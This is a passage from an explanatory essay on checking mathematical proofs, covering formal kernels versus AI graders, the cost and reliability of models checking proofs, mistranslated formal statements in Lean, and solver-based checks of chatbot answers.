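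Claude helped to find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and wrote one of its checkers, and Sutherland and Rubinstein used Claude Code to run their checks. The verdict came from fixed programs, including kernels that Claude did not write. If it had been Claude's opinion, this overlap would be a serious problem. Anyone with a computer that has about 100 GB of memory can download the proof and repeat the checks. Con-leche is therefore an example of a model writing a specialised program rather than absorbing one.

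### What it would cost a model to do the kernel's work

To absorb the kernel, a model would have to check every step of a formal proof itself. The full proof that Sutherland exported for the other kernels is 61.6 GB, or 15 billion tokens at about four characters per token. At an assumed $1 per million tokens, reading it once would cost about $15,000. The con-leche run used about 3.5 hours of processor time, summed across threads, which would cost less than a dollar at typical cloud prices.

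The model would also have to be extraordinarily reliable. The export contains about 1.47 million definitions, theorems and other declarations. If the model had an independent one-in-a-million chance of misjudging each declaration, about 77% of complete checks would contain at least one error.

A model could study the shortened proof for its ideas, but it would have to do much more work to confirm every step. At 20 tokens a line, the proof's 76,000 lines would come to about 1.5 million tokens, which a model could read for a few dollars. Confirming the steps is harder because those lines are instructions that Lean expands, like the last line of the example above. Rubinstein's run with all six kernels took five hours.

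### Models as graders of ordinary proofs

People write most proofs in ordinary language, which a kernel cannot check, but models have become fairly good at checking them. Grayzel tested five models on a sample of 200 olympiad proofs and found that they agreed with human experts 80% to 88% of the time on whether a proof should pass. Failing every proof would have matched the experts 71.5% of the time, because most of the proofs were wrong. GPT-OSS-120B scored highest and cost less than a fifth of a cent per proof, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 85.5% and cost 16 cents.

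Those graders compared each proof with a correct solution, which would not exist for a new theorem. They were also much less strict than a kernel. On the full set, the experts had rejected about one in seven of the proofs that all three open models accepted.

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into correct solutions from the 2025 US Mathematical Olympiad and had two experts and 20 models mark the results from 0 to 7. The experts agreed with each other more closely than any model agreed with the human marks. But the experts gave exactly the same mark only 58% of the time, so part of the disagreement between models and people reflects how hard it is to award partial credit.

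Research mathematics is a harder test. *LemmaBench* (2026) takes lemmas, the smaller results that support a main theorem, from recent papers and asks models to prove them. Human experts accepted between 67% and 83% of the proofs that a model grader had accepted, depending on which model wrote them. The experts reviewed only 44 proofs, so these percentages are rough. The grader could also be too strict, rejecting proofs for imprecise wording that a mathematician would ignore.

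These studies used models from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may well grade better. The panel of models that accepted Claude Opus 5's olympiad proofs in July agreed with the human experts, but because those proofs were correct, the result doesn't show whether the panel would catch an error.

Human referees also miss errors. *AI for Mathematics* (Ju and Dong, 2026) cites a paper published in 2004 by the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. A counterexample to its main result appeared in 2006, but the paper was not retracted until 2023. A model that reads submissions can be useful without being as reliable as a kernel if it finds errors that referees would miss. Some questions, such as whether a historical argument is convincing, have no formal statement for a kernel to check, so either a model or a person has to judge them.

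### Errors in the formal statement

A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes its formal statement, but not that the statement says what its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is 3 or more. In Lean, a natural attempt at the statement is

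`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous than one that makes it false, because a false statement has no valid proof and someone would eventually notice. For example, if a theorem about "every n greater than 5" also requires n to be less than 3, it holds trivially because no such n exists, and the kernel will correctly accept the proof.

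Readers can similarly assume that a paper's Lean code proves more than it does. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main results.

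This risk was unusually low for the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had already put the statement into Mathlib, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes, so neither Alpöge nor Claude had to write it. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap*, all the claims fit in two of the 175,187 files, and two programs confirmed that the theorem in the proof matches Mathlib's statement.

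Other theorems need far more human checking. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a major open problem in geometry, currently needs over 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacks. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The meaning of the formal theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the exceptional groups on the list, and considers the proof's existence the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

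A model can help by translating the formal statement back into English for a person to compare with the original. Ju and Dong warn that models may miss subtle logical differences. If the same model wrote the formal version, it may also repeat any misunderstanding in the translation. Still, this part of checking, like stating problems, could plausibly move into models as they improve.

The same problem arises outside mathematics. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, which Brooker describes, test whether a model's answers agree with a set of documents. A model extracts rules from the documents and facts from the answer. An SMT solver, a program that reasons about logical conditions and numbers, then checks whether the facts are consistent with the rules.

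Suppose a staff handbook says that permanent employees may take parental leave after 12 months' service, and a chatbot tells a temporary worker with 14 months' service that she qualifies. The correct rule is

leave allowed → permanent AND months of service ≥ 12.

The solver would find a contradiction and reject the answer. But if the model left out "permanent" when it translated the handbook, the solver would accept the answer without making any error in its reasoning.

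The company can reduce this risk by having someone review the translated rules once, before the solver applies them to thousands of answers. The facts are harder to review because they change with every conversation. If an employee writes in December that she has worked there "since last March", she could mean nine months or 21. If the model assumes 21, the solver will approve her leave even if the true figure is nine. Having the same model reread her message may not help, because it could make the same assumption again.
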